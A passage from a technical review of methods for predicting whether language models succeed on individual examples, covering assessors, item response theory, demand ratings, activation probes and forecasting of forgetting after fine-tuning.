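3. Count the examples whose accuracy falls by at least the same threshold from one mixed group to the other.
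4. Subtract the second count from the first.

With a threshold of 40 points, 4.22% of examples got worse from the smallest BERT to the largest, compared with 0.35% between the mixed groups. Subtracting the second figure from the first shows that the larger model was really worse on at least 3.9% of examples. This is a minimum because, on examples where the larger model is at least as good, a large apparent drop is at least as likely between the mixed groups as between the sizes. On average, the subtraction therefore removes at least as many false declines as the 4.22% includes. The threshold also excludes many small but real declines.

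Across three tasks, the larger model was worse on at least 1 to 4% of examples, even though its overall accuracy was 2 to 10 points higher. Wrong labels explain some of these declines. On the sentence task, one of the researchers checked examples that the smallest models nearly always got right and the largest nearly always got wrong. The labels were clearly correct for 66% of them, compared with 86% of other examples. The researchers found no pattern in the correctly labeled ones that would help predict them.

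Examples that improved from the smallest BERT to the medium one tended to improve again from the medium to the largest, but the trend was weak. Among examples with similar accuracy at the medium size, the correlation between the two improvements was only 0.03 to 0.33, so an example's past improvement is a poor predictor of its next one.

These BERT models are tiny by current standards, and the exact percentages may not apply to modern ones. The method would also usually be too expensive for the largest models, since it needs at least two pretrained copies of each size.

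### Sudden jumps under a smooth average

Some irregular behavior on single examples is not random. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained five copies of a 124-million-parameter model, each with a different seed and order of training data, and followed the loss on a million individual tokens from unseen text. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a single token often rose or fell suddenly.

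Some of the changes were large. The researchers looked at 269 tokens that the models predicted very well by the end of training but had predicted much worse at some earlier point. For 92% of these, the loss had suddenly risen by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. A rise that large cuts the probability of the correct token to less than a fifth of its earlier value. Anyone who extrapolated the curve from the middle of such a rise would have badly underestimated the final model's performance on that token.

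The jumps tended to recur in all five runs. A typical token's loss curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. A finished run can therefore help forecast single examples in another run of the same recipe, even when the early part of the new run shows no sign of a jump. But all five models had the same design and were trained on the same text, so the jumps may come at different times, or not at all, with a different recipe.

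### Why per-item results are scarce

A predictor for single examples has to learn from results on single examples, which researchers rarely publish. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert et al., 2023) cites a 2018 analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their evaluation results. That analysis predates current language models, but the reasons Burnell and colleagues give for incomplete reporting still seem relevant. Conferences limit space, and researchers get little credit for cleaning and documenting their results. Some also fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish a follow-up analysis first.

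Because results on individual questions are scarce, researchers have turned to average scores. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that puts different benchmarks on a common scale. It uses average scores because question-level results were not available for many of the benchmarks.

The burden of storing and sharing the data is a weaker explanation. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that testers already have every response when they calculate the average, so they don't need to run the model again to share the responses. They still have to convert, check and upload the files, and someone has to maintain a shared archive. Published test questions may also end up in training data, so the paper suggests holding back some questions or releasing the results after a delay.

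Recreating lost results costs far more. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared collection of about 230,000 evaluation runs and estimates that repeating them all would cost about $221,000 at a mid-range model's prices. The estimate assumes short questions and answers, so tests that require long reasoning or many steps would cost much more.

Results can also go out of date. A company can change a closed model without changing its name, and outsiders cannot rerun the earlier version. The problem also affects open models. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public collection that includes results for each question, and compared the old and new scores question by question. On one test of facts, the scores agreed on about 92% of questions, and random sampling of answers might explain the rest. On another test, the published answers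 from Pythia models were empty and had scored zero, while the new runs produced real answers. On a third, the two runs had selected different questions.

Random disagreement on 8% of questions may barely change an average, but it limits how accurately anyone can predict single answers from the old record. Disagreements are also hard to explain because more than 98% of the runs in the collection lack the name of the service that ran the model.

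### Who needs more than an average?

A developer who compares data recipes will train one model and use it for every question, so the recipe with the best average is usually the right choice, even if another would do better on some questions. This probably helps explain why research has concentrated on averages, since many forecasting methods are meant for developers choosing a training setup.

But results on single questions are useful to these developers too. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so comparing two models question by question removes much of the noise. Wang illustrated this with HumanEval, which has 164 questions. If two models score around 50% and only their averages are known, the gap has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models on each question lowers this to about 8 points. Also averaging many answers to each question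 lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

In another example, Wang compared two training runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Their average scores were too noisy to show which run was better. Comparing the runs task by task, which is impossible if only the averages are saved, gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, still short of the usual threshold of about 2. When Wang also averaged each task's results over five neighboring checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors.

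### What has changed by 2026

Much more data is now available. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduced OpenEval, the most detailed collection, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. That is still at most about 15% of the responses needed to cover every model on every question, and some datasets have results from only 11 models.

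OpenEval also shows that an average score can hide patterns across individual examples. One of its tests has 1,000 simple deduction puzzles about which animal another animal fears. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models solved them, the groups closely matched the correct answers. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models' results therefore depend partly on which animals they tend to name, and a predictor could use the answer word to estimate which models will succeed.

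The collection by Batzner and colleagues is broader, with 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but files with results for each question are optional. About 71% of its runs come from a site that collects scores from research papers, which usually report only averages.

Research on single examples has grown most in routing, the task of choosing a model for each query. A router might send an easy question to a cheap model and a hard one to an expensive model, so it has to estimate which models will succeed. *LLMRank* (2025) uses RouterBench, a 2024 collection of 11 models' answers to 36,497 prompts. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) covers 33 models and 21 datasets. A survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), sorts routing methods into six families.

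Routing is attractive because models often fail on different questions. *LLM Router* (2026) reports that in a pool of leading models, some succeeded and others failed on 62% of questions. In a pool of small models, the figure was 86%. Average scores don't show which model to pick for those questions. Choosing is still difficult despite more research. In *LLMRouterBench*'s tests, most routing methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

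Other researchers use results on single questions to shorten tests. They run a new model on a small selection of questions and estimate its results on the rest from how earlier models answered. The reference list of *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) includes about a dozen papers on routing and at least two on making benchmarks cheaper to run.

Most of this work concerns existing models, and the records rarely describe how developers trained them. In Batzner and colleagues' collection, only about 3% of entries give even the number of parameters, when all 31 reporting formats are weighted equally. Such records can help a user guess whether an existing model will answer a question, but not how the answer would change with more training data or a different training recipe. To study that, researchers still mostly have to train their own series of models, as Zhong and colleagues did, so Jin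 and Ren's description remains accurate for predicting single examples across training setups.

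## How well can success on a single example be predicted?

Researchers often predict success on a single example with an assessor, a separate predictor that estimates the probability that a given model will succeed. It can use the example's text, other models' results, or the given model's internal state and stated confidence.

The timing of the prediction matters too. An assessor that uses only the question's text can make a forecast without running the model. One that uses the model's internal state needs the model to process the question but not to generate an answer. A judge that sees the finished answer has more information, but by then the model has already used the compute needed to generate it.

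### Scoring forecasts for single examples

Most of this research reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model gets questions A and B right and C and D wrong, and the forecasts for A to D are 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs that match a success with a failure, all but B and C are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

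A high AUROC doesn't mean that the predicted probabilities are accurate. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo point out in *100 instances is all you need* (2024) that an assessor could give every success a 0.51 probability of success and every failure 0.49, and still have an AUROC of 1. Researchers therefore also check calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match actual success rates.

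Randomness in a model's answers also limits AUROC. In the earlier example, where a model has a 0.95 chance of success on half the questions and 0.45 on the rest, predicting each question's probability exactly gives an AUROC of only 0.80.

### Predicting from the text alone

A model that always fails is easy to predict but useless. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, therefore score a model and its assessor together. The user chooses an error rate, and the score is the largest share of questions that the user can accept, starting with the highest forecasts, without exceeding that rate. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

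| Forecast | Questions | Right answers | Share accepted at this threshold | Error rate among accepted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 20 | 16 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 80% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 100% | 30% |

A user who can tolerate a 10% error rate on accepted questions would set the threshold at 0.80 and accept 60 questions. The other 40 could go to a person or a stronger model. If the forecasts were random, rejecting questions would leave the error rate at about 30%, so no threshold would reliably meet the target.

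PredictaBoard tested assessors on 41 models, including three versions of GPT-4o, using the 11,383 questions of MMLU-Pro. It turned each question into numbers in four ways, ranging from word counts to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). It then trained three kinds of classifier on each of the four numerical versions, which gave 492 model-assessor pairs.

Most assessors had an AUROC close to 0.5, and the best were near 0.7. With a tolerated error rate of 20%, the best pairs of model and assessor could accept a useful share of questions, partly because the strongest model already answered 75% correctly. The accepted share dropped sharply at 10%, and below 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. It was also lower on BIG-bench Hard, which was not in the assessors' training data.

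The largest errors suggest why a question's text is a limited guide to whether a model will answer it correctly. In the assessor's worst forecasts for the most accurate version of GPT-4o, the unexpected failures were mostly on short questions, many of which looked straightforward, and the unexpected successes were on very long questions, many about law or engineering. The forecasts were reasonable given the text, but GPT-4o didn't fail on the questions a reader would expect it to.

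### Using other models' answers

If other models have already answered a question, their results show how hard it is. Item response theory, first developed for tests of people, uses such results to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. In a common version, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the probability rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With θ = 1.0, b = 0.2 and a = 1.5, the exponent is −1.2 and P is 0.77.

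Estimating the constants a and b for a question requires earlier models' answers to it and the correct answer to grade them against. The method can therefore predict a new model's performance only on questions that earlier models have already answered. One variant, the linear logistic test model, avoids this limit by calculating a question's difficulty from its features.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo used earlier models' answers to help predict whether a new model would answer a new question correctly. They first tested each new model on about 100 reference questions. A general assessor, trained on the earlier models' answers, then made the prediction from which reference questions the new model got right and from features of the new question, often its similarity to each reference question. If the new question closely resembles two that the model got wrong, the assessor can lower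 its forecast.

The researchers tested this on two collections. The first was part of HELM-Lite, with 4,285 questions and 30 models, and they held out the Claude and Llama models for testing. For the second, KindsOfReasoning, they combined 22 datasets into 37,529 questions and ran 14 OpenAI models on them. There they trained the assessor on the older models and tested it on four versions of GPT-4.

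When the questions were split at random, the general assessor did almost as well as an assessor built for each test model alone. It used each test model's graded answers to only 100 reference questions, while the separate assessors used more than 26,000 per model on KindsOfReasoning. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as more advanced selection methods.

Predictions were less accurate when the researchers held out a whole kind of task, such as arithmetic or legal questions. No method was consistently best. The general assessor sometimes did worse than one that ignored the new model's 100 answers, or one that used only those answers. Even the separate assessors did poorly on some of the held-out tasks, so a shortage of graded answers can't be the only cause. The features may have captured patterns that apply only to the training tasks, or the models' success on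 new tasks may be hard to predict from any features. All the models date from early 2024 or before.

### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced embeddings with ratings that people can understand. Its 18 scales measure how much a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

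GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, from 0 to 5 or above, using written descriptions of each level and three example questions per level. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings they agreed on.

The same scales can describe a model. For each scale, the researchers grouped questions by level, leaving out those with a higher rating on any other scale, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which the curve reaches 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences. The 18 abilities make up the model's profile.

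Comparing a model's profile with a question's ratings gives a rough forecast and a reason for it. If the model's logical reasoning is at level 2 and the question demands level 4, the model will probably fail. The main accuracy results come instead from random forests, which average many decision trees. Each of 15 models has its own forest, trained to predict the model's success from a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

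They compared it with a random forest that used embeddings and with a Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

| Questions tested | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
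| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned Llama on familiar tasks, but they held up much better on new benchmarks. The embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on the new benchmarks. Their AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.40, so GPT-4o's successes tended to get lower forecasts than its failures. The embeddings were averages of GloVe word vectors, an old and simple method, so the fine-tuned Llama is the fairer comparison.

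The figures for familiar tasks may overstate how well assessors predict success on individual questions, because an assessor can do well just by recognizing which task a question comes from. R² computed over many tasks at once has the same problem. This would help explain why embeddings reached 0.805 here, while the best PredictaBoard assessors reached about 0.7 on a single benchmark. Holding out whole benchmarks removes much of this advantage.

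The forecasts based on demand ratings were also well calibrated. The average gap between forecast and actual success rates was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

Reasoning models were harder to predict on new benchmarks. AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 got 84% of the collection right. Models have improved a lot since then, so a useful profile of a current model would require even harder questions.

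Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version later published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This figure may be the AUROC of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's success on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of correct forecasts.

Training the random forest for one model takes four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. But before the forest can make a prediction, a language model has to rate each new question on all the scales. If the user's model is cheap to run, running it and checking the answer may cost less than predicting whether it will succeed.

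### Reading the model's internal state

A model's activations are the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a probe, usually a very simple predictor, to forecast success from the activations at the end of the question. This requires access to the model's internals.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest possible probes. They averaged the model's activations over questions it answered correctly and over questions it answered incorrectly, then drew a line from the second average to the first. A new question's score is its position along that line, measured from the midpoint between the averages. Suppose there are only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for incorrect ones. The midpoint is (2, 1), so a question with activations (2.6, 4) scores 0.6, which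 is on the side of correct answers. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for both groups.

The researchers trained the probe on trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other subjects. They compared it with assessors that used OpenAI embeddings of the question and with the model's own stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. The probe's AUROC was higher than that of the best alternative by 0.10 to 0.22 on famous people's birth years and by 0.05 to 0.18 on the countries of cities. On new trivia questions, an embedding assessor did slightly better than the probe. As with the demand ratings, the probe's advantage appeared on questions of a different kind from those used in training.

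The probe worked well with only 160 training questions, and it did as well with 2,560 as with the full set of more than 48,000. But its predictions were close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and none of the other methods did well there either. The probe may be able to detect whether a model has stored a fact as soon as the model has read the question, but success on a math problem also depends on steps the model has not taken yet.

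Probes predict success on math questions better when they are trained on math questions. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes on math and coding problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe's average AUROC on three math tests was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for a predictor based on word frequencies and 0.67 for one based on question length. On coding problems, predictors that used only the text often did nearly as well as probes that used the model's activations. For a small coding model that solved 14% of the problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.91 and the word-frequency predictor's was 0.86.

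More reasoning made success harder to forecast. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has three levels of reasoning effort, and the researchers predicted whether the most common of five answers would be right:

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC, simple probe | AUROC, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

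The neural network did much better than the simple probe at high effort, which suggests that the activations still contained useful information in a more complicated form. But it did worse at medium effort, and some of these differences may be noise because there were so few failures to learn from. A long chain of reasoning also gives a model more chances to find or correct a mistake after the probe's prediction.

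Even moderately accurate forecasts can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose a model for each problem in a set of math problems, and matched the accuracy of their best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

Some of what probes detect may be confidence instead of correctness, and a probe that detects confidence will wrongly predict success when the model is confident in a wrong answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes probes of Gemma 3 27B's activations just before the model answered multiple-choice questions. The activations explained 58% of the variation in a calibrated measure of the model's confidence, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the confidence measure itself.

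### Once the model has started writing

A probe can also be applied after the model has begun to reason. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes one that reads the activations 48 tokens into the reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.758 on 412 responses that a detector had classified as not yet stating an answer. Only 45 of the final answers were wrong, so the estimate is rough. The detector also missed 15 responses that had stated an answer by that point.

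*LLM Microscope* (2025) predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy from activations at the first output token. This accuracy should be compared with a baseline, because always predicting success would also be 75% accurate for a model that gets 75% of questions right. The model's own estimates of its correctness were poorly calibrated.

Judging a complete answer, for example by showing a model its own answer and asking for the probability that it is true, is a different task from predicting success before the model answers. Such judgments can catch errors before anyone acts on them, but they can't help choose which model to run. PredictaBoard excludes assessors that use the model's output, partly because a model could give wrong but persuasive answers.

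### How well do people do?

People seem to be poor at predicting whether a model will succeed on a single example, at least with models from 2024 and earlier, according to the evidence reviewed in PredictaBoard. In an online challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, people predicted which questions GPT-4 would get right only slightly better than chance. In another experiment, people who had seen some of a model's answers overestimated how well it would do on other questions, especially with larger models and when mistakes had serious consequences.

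People who read a model's explanation for a statement still couldn't reliably judge whether the statement was correct, even when the model's internal probabilities were well calibrated.

One likely reason is that people expect a model to struggle with the questions they find hard themselves. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared how hard about 4,000 math contest problems were for people and for models, using students' results to measure human difficulty. Forecasts based on GPT-OSS-20B's activations predicted its failures better than the students' results did. The forecasts also agreed less with human difficulty as the model's reasoning effort rose.

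Probes trained on the model's activations predicted how difficult problems were for humans with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, and predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. Measurement error may explain part of the gap, since the student results came from large numbers of people, while the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B came from five answers per problem.

I would not conclude from this that assessors are better than people, because the experiments used different questions and models.

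### Building a dataset forecast from single examples

Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, argue that adding up forecasts for single examples can work where a curve through the average scores fails. They invented ten systems of increasing size and a test with 1,000 questions in two groups. Scores improved with size at a different rate in each group. These simpler invented numbers show the idea:

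| System size | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 score | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group 2 score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The averages for the first three systems lie on a straight line, and extending that line gives a perfect 1.00 at size 100. A forecaster who looks at each group separately can see that Group 1 is about to reach its maximum and only Group 2 can keep improving, which gives the correct forecast of 0.75.

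In their own example, the researchers fitted a curve to the average scores of the seven smallest language models and trained a small neural network on the same models' scores on individual questions. The curve kept rising in nearly a straight line, but the network correctly predicted that scores would improve more slowly for the three largest models.

Schellaert and colleagues called the example exaggerated and idealistic. They told the network which group each question belonged to, but a real forecaster would have to discover the groups from the text. The example-level fits in PassUntil use the same principle with real models, but they need many sampled answers for each question.

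The way forecasters combine predictions for individual questions also matters. Schellaert and colleagues give a formula that averages the most likely score for each question. This works badly when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If a model has a 60% chance of success on every question, success is the most likely result on each, so the formula predicts a score of 100%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives an expected score of 60%.

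Calibration matters more than AUROC for forecasting a model's accuracy on a whole dataset. An assessor that predicts the model's true average accuracy for every question has an AUROC of 0.5, but its dataset forecast is exactly right. If an assessor ranks the questions perfectly but every probability is 10 percentage points too high, its dataset forecast is too high by the same amount, however many questions the test has.

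An assessor also needs the training setup as an input to forecast the performance of a model that hasn't been trained yet. The demand-based assessors can't make such forecasts because each one learns from the answers of a single existing model. Schellaert and colleagues proposed training one assessor on records of each system's size, data, training methods and score on every question, but such records are still scarce.

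## Can we predict which examples a model will forget?

Fine-tuning a language model on new material can make it fail questions it used to answer correctly, which researchers call forgetting. Forecasting which answers will go wrong requires predicting how a change in training will affect individual examples.

Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after fine-tuning, but 12% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted these changes separately and corrected for lucky guesses. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, and its guesses before and after are independent, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is

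(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

for accuracy a before fine-tuning and b after. In the example this is (0.30/3) × 0.30 = 0.03, which leaves 9% as real forgetting.

In a comparison of nearly 30 models with the versions they started from, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Some of the measured forgetting may still be noise, because the models chose their answers partly at random and the measure corrects only for guessing.

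### Forecasting the damage from one correction

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned a model on one question it had got wrong, usually for 30 steps, then looked for new mistakes among 3,600 examples from tasks it had already learned. Some of these mistakes were hard to explain. For example, correcting FLAN-T5's answer to a question about public relations made it wrongly decide that two questions about losing weight quickly were not duplicates.

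The simplest of the three forecasting methods compared is a frequency baseline, which predicts that the model will forget an example if earlier corrections made it forget that example often enough.

The second method uses logits, the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities. The public relations correction lowered the logits of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78 on that question. This had no effect there, because both tokens were already very unlikely. But a small part of the change carried over to the weight-loss example:

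| Token | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| not | −2.30 | −2.56 |
| duplicates | −2.23 | −2.63 |

The correct answer, "duplicates", had a narrow lead and lost it. The method predicts such transfers with

logit change on the earlier example = K × logit change on the corrected example

where K depends on the two examples. Calculating K from the model's gradients is too expensive, so Jin and Ren trained a language model to estimate it.

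The third method skips the logits. It turns each example into a list of numbers, h, and calculates

probability of forgetting = 1 / (1 + exp(−(hᵢ·hⱼ + bⱼ)))

for correction i and earlier example j. The product hᵢ·hⱼ measures how the two examples interact, and bⱼ reflects how often the model forgot example j after other corrections.

Models forgot only 1% to 10% of examples, so predicting that they forget nothing would be at least 90% accurate. Jin and Ren therefore used F1, which is twice the number of forgotten examples correctly predicted, divided by the sum of the number predicted to be forgotten and the number actually forgotten. If a model forgets 100 examples, and 70 of the 120 predicted to be forgotten are among them, F1 is 140/220, or about 64 on a scale of 100.

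| F1 | BART0, all parameters trained | FLAN-T5 780M, all parameters trained | FLAN-T5 780M, LoRA | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline | 56 | 48 | 44 | 41 |
| Logit transfer | 57 | 41 | 37 | 31 |
| Learned representations | 67 | 52 | 49 | 43 |

The method that compares representations beat the baseline by 11 points on BART0, a model with 400 million parameters, but by only 2 to 5 points on FLAN-T5. Logit transfer did worse than the baseline on FLAN-T5, probably because the estimate of K was too simple for that model.

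When the corrections came from unfamiliar tasks, the representation method's F1 on BART0 fell from 75 to 50, and the baseline's fell from 60 to 46. Without bⱼ, the term for how easily an example is forgotten, the representation method scored only 35 on those tasks. So what it had learned about which examples are easy to forget mostly carried over, rather than what it had learned about how two examples interact.

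Forecasts also got worse as corrections accumulated. On FLAN-T5, F1 fell from 40 after 10 corrections to 12 after 200. Keeping examples flagged in earlier forecasts raised these scores to 49 and 23.

The method's main advantage is that it needs little computation. Jin and Ren estimate that a forecast takes 1/6,700 of the computation needed to rerun the updated model on all 3,600 examples, though their operation counts imply about 1/67,000. Neither figure includes training the predictor or collecting the corrections it learns from.

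### Completing a table of tasks and examples

In a later study, Jin and Ren fine-tuned models on whole tasks and measured how much the loss on each earlier example rose. They put the results in a table with a row for each new task and a column for each earlier example. The table for OLMo-7B has 85 rows and 141,876 columns.

These tables have a simple structure. For the OLMo models, matrix factorization explained at least about 69% of the variation with three numbers per task and three per example, and over half with one number for each. In the one-number case, forgetting is the task's number times the example's number, so the same examples are forgotten most whatever the model learns.

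In a comparison using 19 tasks, three numbers explained more than 88% of the variation in forgetting for Pythia and MPT, but only about 65% for the newer OLMo2.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, give a possible reason for the simple structure. They derived a formula that predicts forgetting before the new training starts. In tests on image models, one to six directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the change in outputs. The formula is exact only when training is limited to a linear final layer, so it is at best an approximation for Jin and Ren's models.

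Jin and Ren found almost no relationship between forgetting and the similarity of an old example to the new task. They measured similarity using text and gradients (the directions in which training would push the parameters), and every correlation with forgetting was between -0.1 and 0.1. However, *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports that forgetting was concentrated in examples whose gradients most strongly opposed those of the new material. The results could both be right, because the 2026 paper compared only examples with opposing gradients and counted wrong answers instead of measuring loss.

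To complete a new row, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on 30 randomly chosen examples and estimated the rest. This invented table, in thousandths of a unit of loss, needs only one number per task and example:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Task B | 4 | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| New task | 6 | 12 | ? | ? |

The two measured values are three times those for Task A, so factorization predicts 30 and 60 for the missing cells. An additive baseline can only add the same amount to each example's mean over Tasks A and B. The new task's measured values are on average 4.5 above these means, so the baseline predicts 15 + 4.5 = 19.5 and 30 + 4.5 = 34.5 for the missing cells.

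The real forecasts used five numbers per task. Jin and Ren also tried nearest neighbors, which averages the rows of earlier tasks that had similar results on the 30 examples, and a version of their earlier method that compares learned representations. The table gives each method's RMSE, which is comparable only within a row.

| Model | New task | Additive | Nearest neighbors | Factorization | Learned representations |
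|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Familiar kind | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.80 | 2.81 |
| OLMo-1B | Unfamiliar kind | 2.81 | 2.84 | 2.82 | 3.53 |
| OLMo-7B | Familiar kind | 7.40 | 7.33 | 7.14 | 7.44 |
| OLMo-7B | Unfamiliar kind | 5.83 | 5.83 | 5.76 | 6.16 |
| MPT-7B | Familiar kind | 13.33 | 12.80 | 10.41 | 13.86 |
| MPT-7B | Unfamiliar kind | 10.02 | 7.71 | 7.03 | 10.59 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | Familiar kind | 15.57 | 14.30 | 13.74 | 13.94 |
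| OLMo-7B-Instruct | Unfamiliar kind | 38.90 | 38.77 | 40.47 | 41.22 |

The additive baseline assumes that each example has its usual amount of forgetting, plus a fixed amount for the task. Factorization cut this baseline's error by 22% to 30% on MPT, but by 4% or less on OLMo-7B and almost not at all on OLMo-1B. On the instruction-tuned model, it did better than the baseline on familiar kinds of task and slightly worse on unfamiliar ones. For most of these models, then, the baseline predicts forgetting about as well as factorization does.

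The 30 measurements come from a model already fine-tuned on the new task, so the method avoids checking the other examples but still requires the fine-tuning.

### Replaying the examples at risk

Developers can reduce forgetting through replay, which mixes earlier examples into the new training. They usually pick these examples at random, but a forecast lets them pick the ones most at risk. In their first study, Jin and Ren corrected a series of errors and measured the relative drop in exact-match score on the earlier examples:

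| Examples replayed | BART0 | FLAN-T5 780M, all parameters trained | FLAN-T5 780M, LoRA | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| Random | 5.8% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Chosen by frequency | 4.6% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Chosen by learned representations | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Truly forgotten | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Targeted replay clearly beat random replay, although the test set included the replayed examples. It also did better on separate examples from the same tasks, where the larger FLAN-T5 scored 46.6 without replay, 47.5 with random replay and 49.3 with targeted replay.

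A developer could instead replay more random examples. For the 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5 with all parameters trained, Jin and Ren estimated that matching targeted replay would take two to five times as many, but their own figures suggest that twice as many would be more than enough.

The later study measured forgetting only on examples that were never replayed. In most settings, loss on these examples rose significantly less when Jin and Ren used factorization forecasts to choose which examples to replay than when they replayed random ones. But they had to fine-tune each model twice, once to make the forecast and once with replay. A version that used less compute replayed random examples for the first tenth of training, then switched to examples chosen using the forecast. This gave a significant improvement in three settings.

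The gains did not extend to general benchmarks. Fine-tuning OLMo-7B-Instruct on four new tasks cut its average score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 39.9 to 21.0. The score was still 21.0 with random replay and 21.1 with targeted replay. Differences on the other benchmarks were also small, and none was statistically significant. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, but it defines forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data, which may be only weakly related to benchmark scores.

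### Limits on the risk to a single fact

A developer may want to know how likely an update is to make a model forget a particular fact. Su and Zhang (2026) studied this in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, using models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tracked each fact's margin, which is the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable alternative. The model forgets the fact when the margin falls below zero.

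Researchers first made small changes to the parameters in eight directions and measured how each margin responded. The resulting linear model predicted the effects of other small changes, usually with a correlation above 0.97, but five forecasts of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any they had used to test the linear model.

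Su and Zhang then used the same measurements to calculate an upper limit on the risk:

chance of forgetting ≤ exp(−m² / (2(V + cm/3))), where m = a − R

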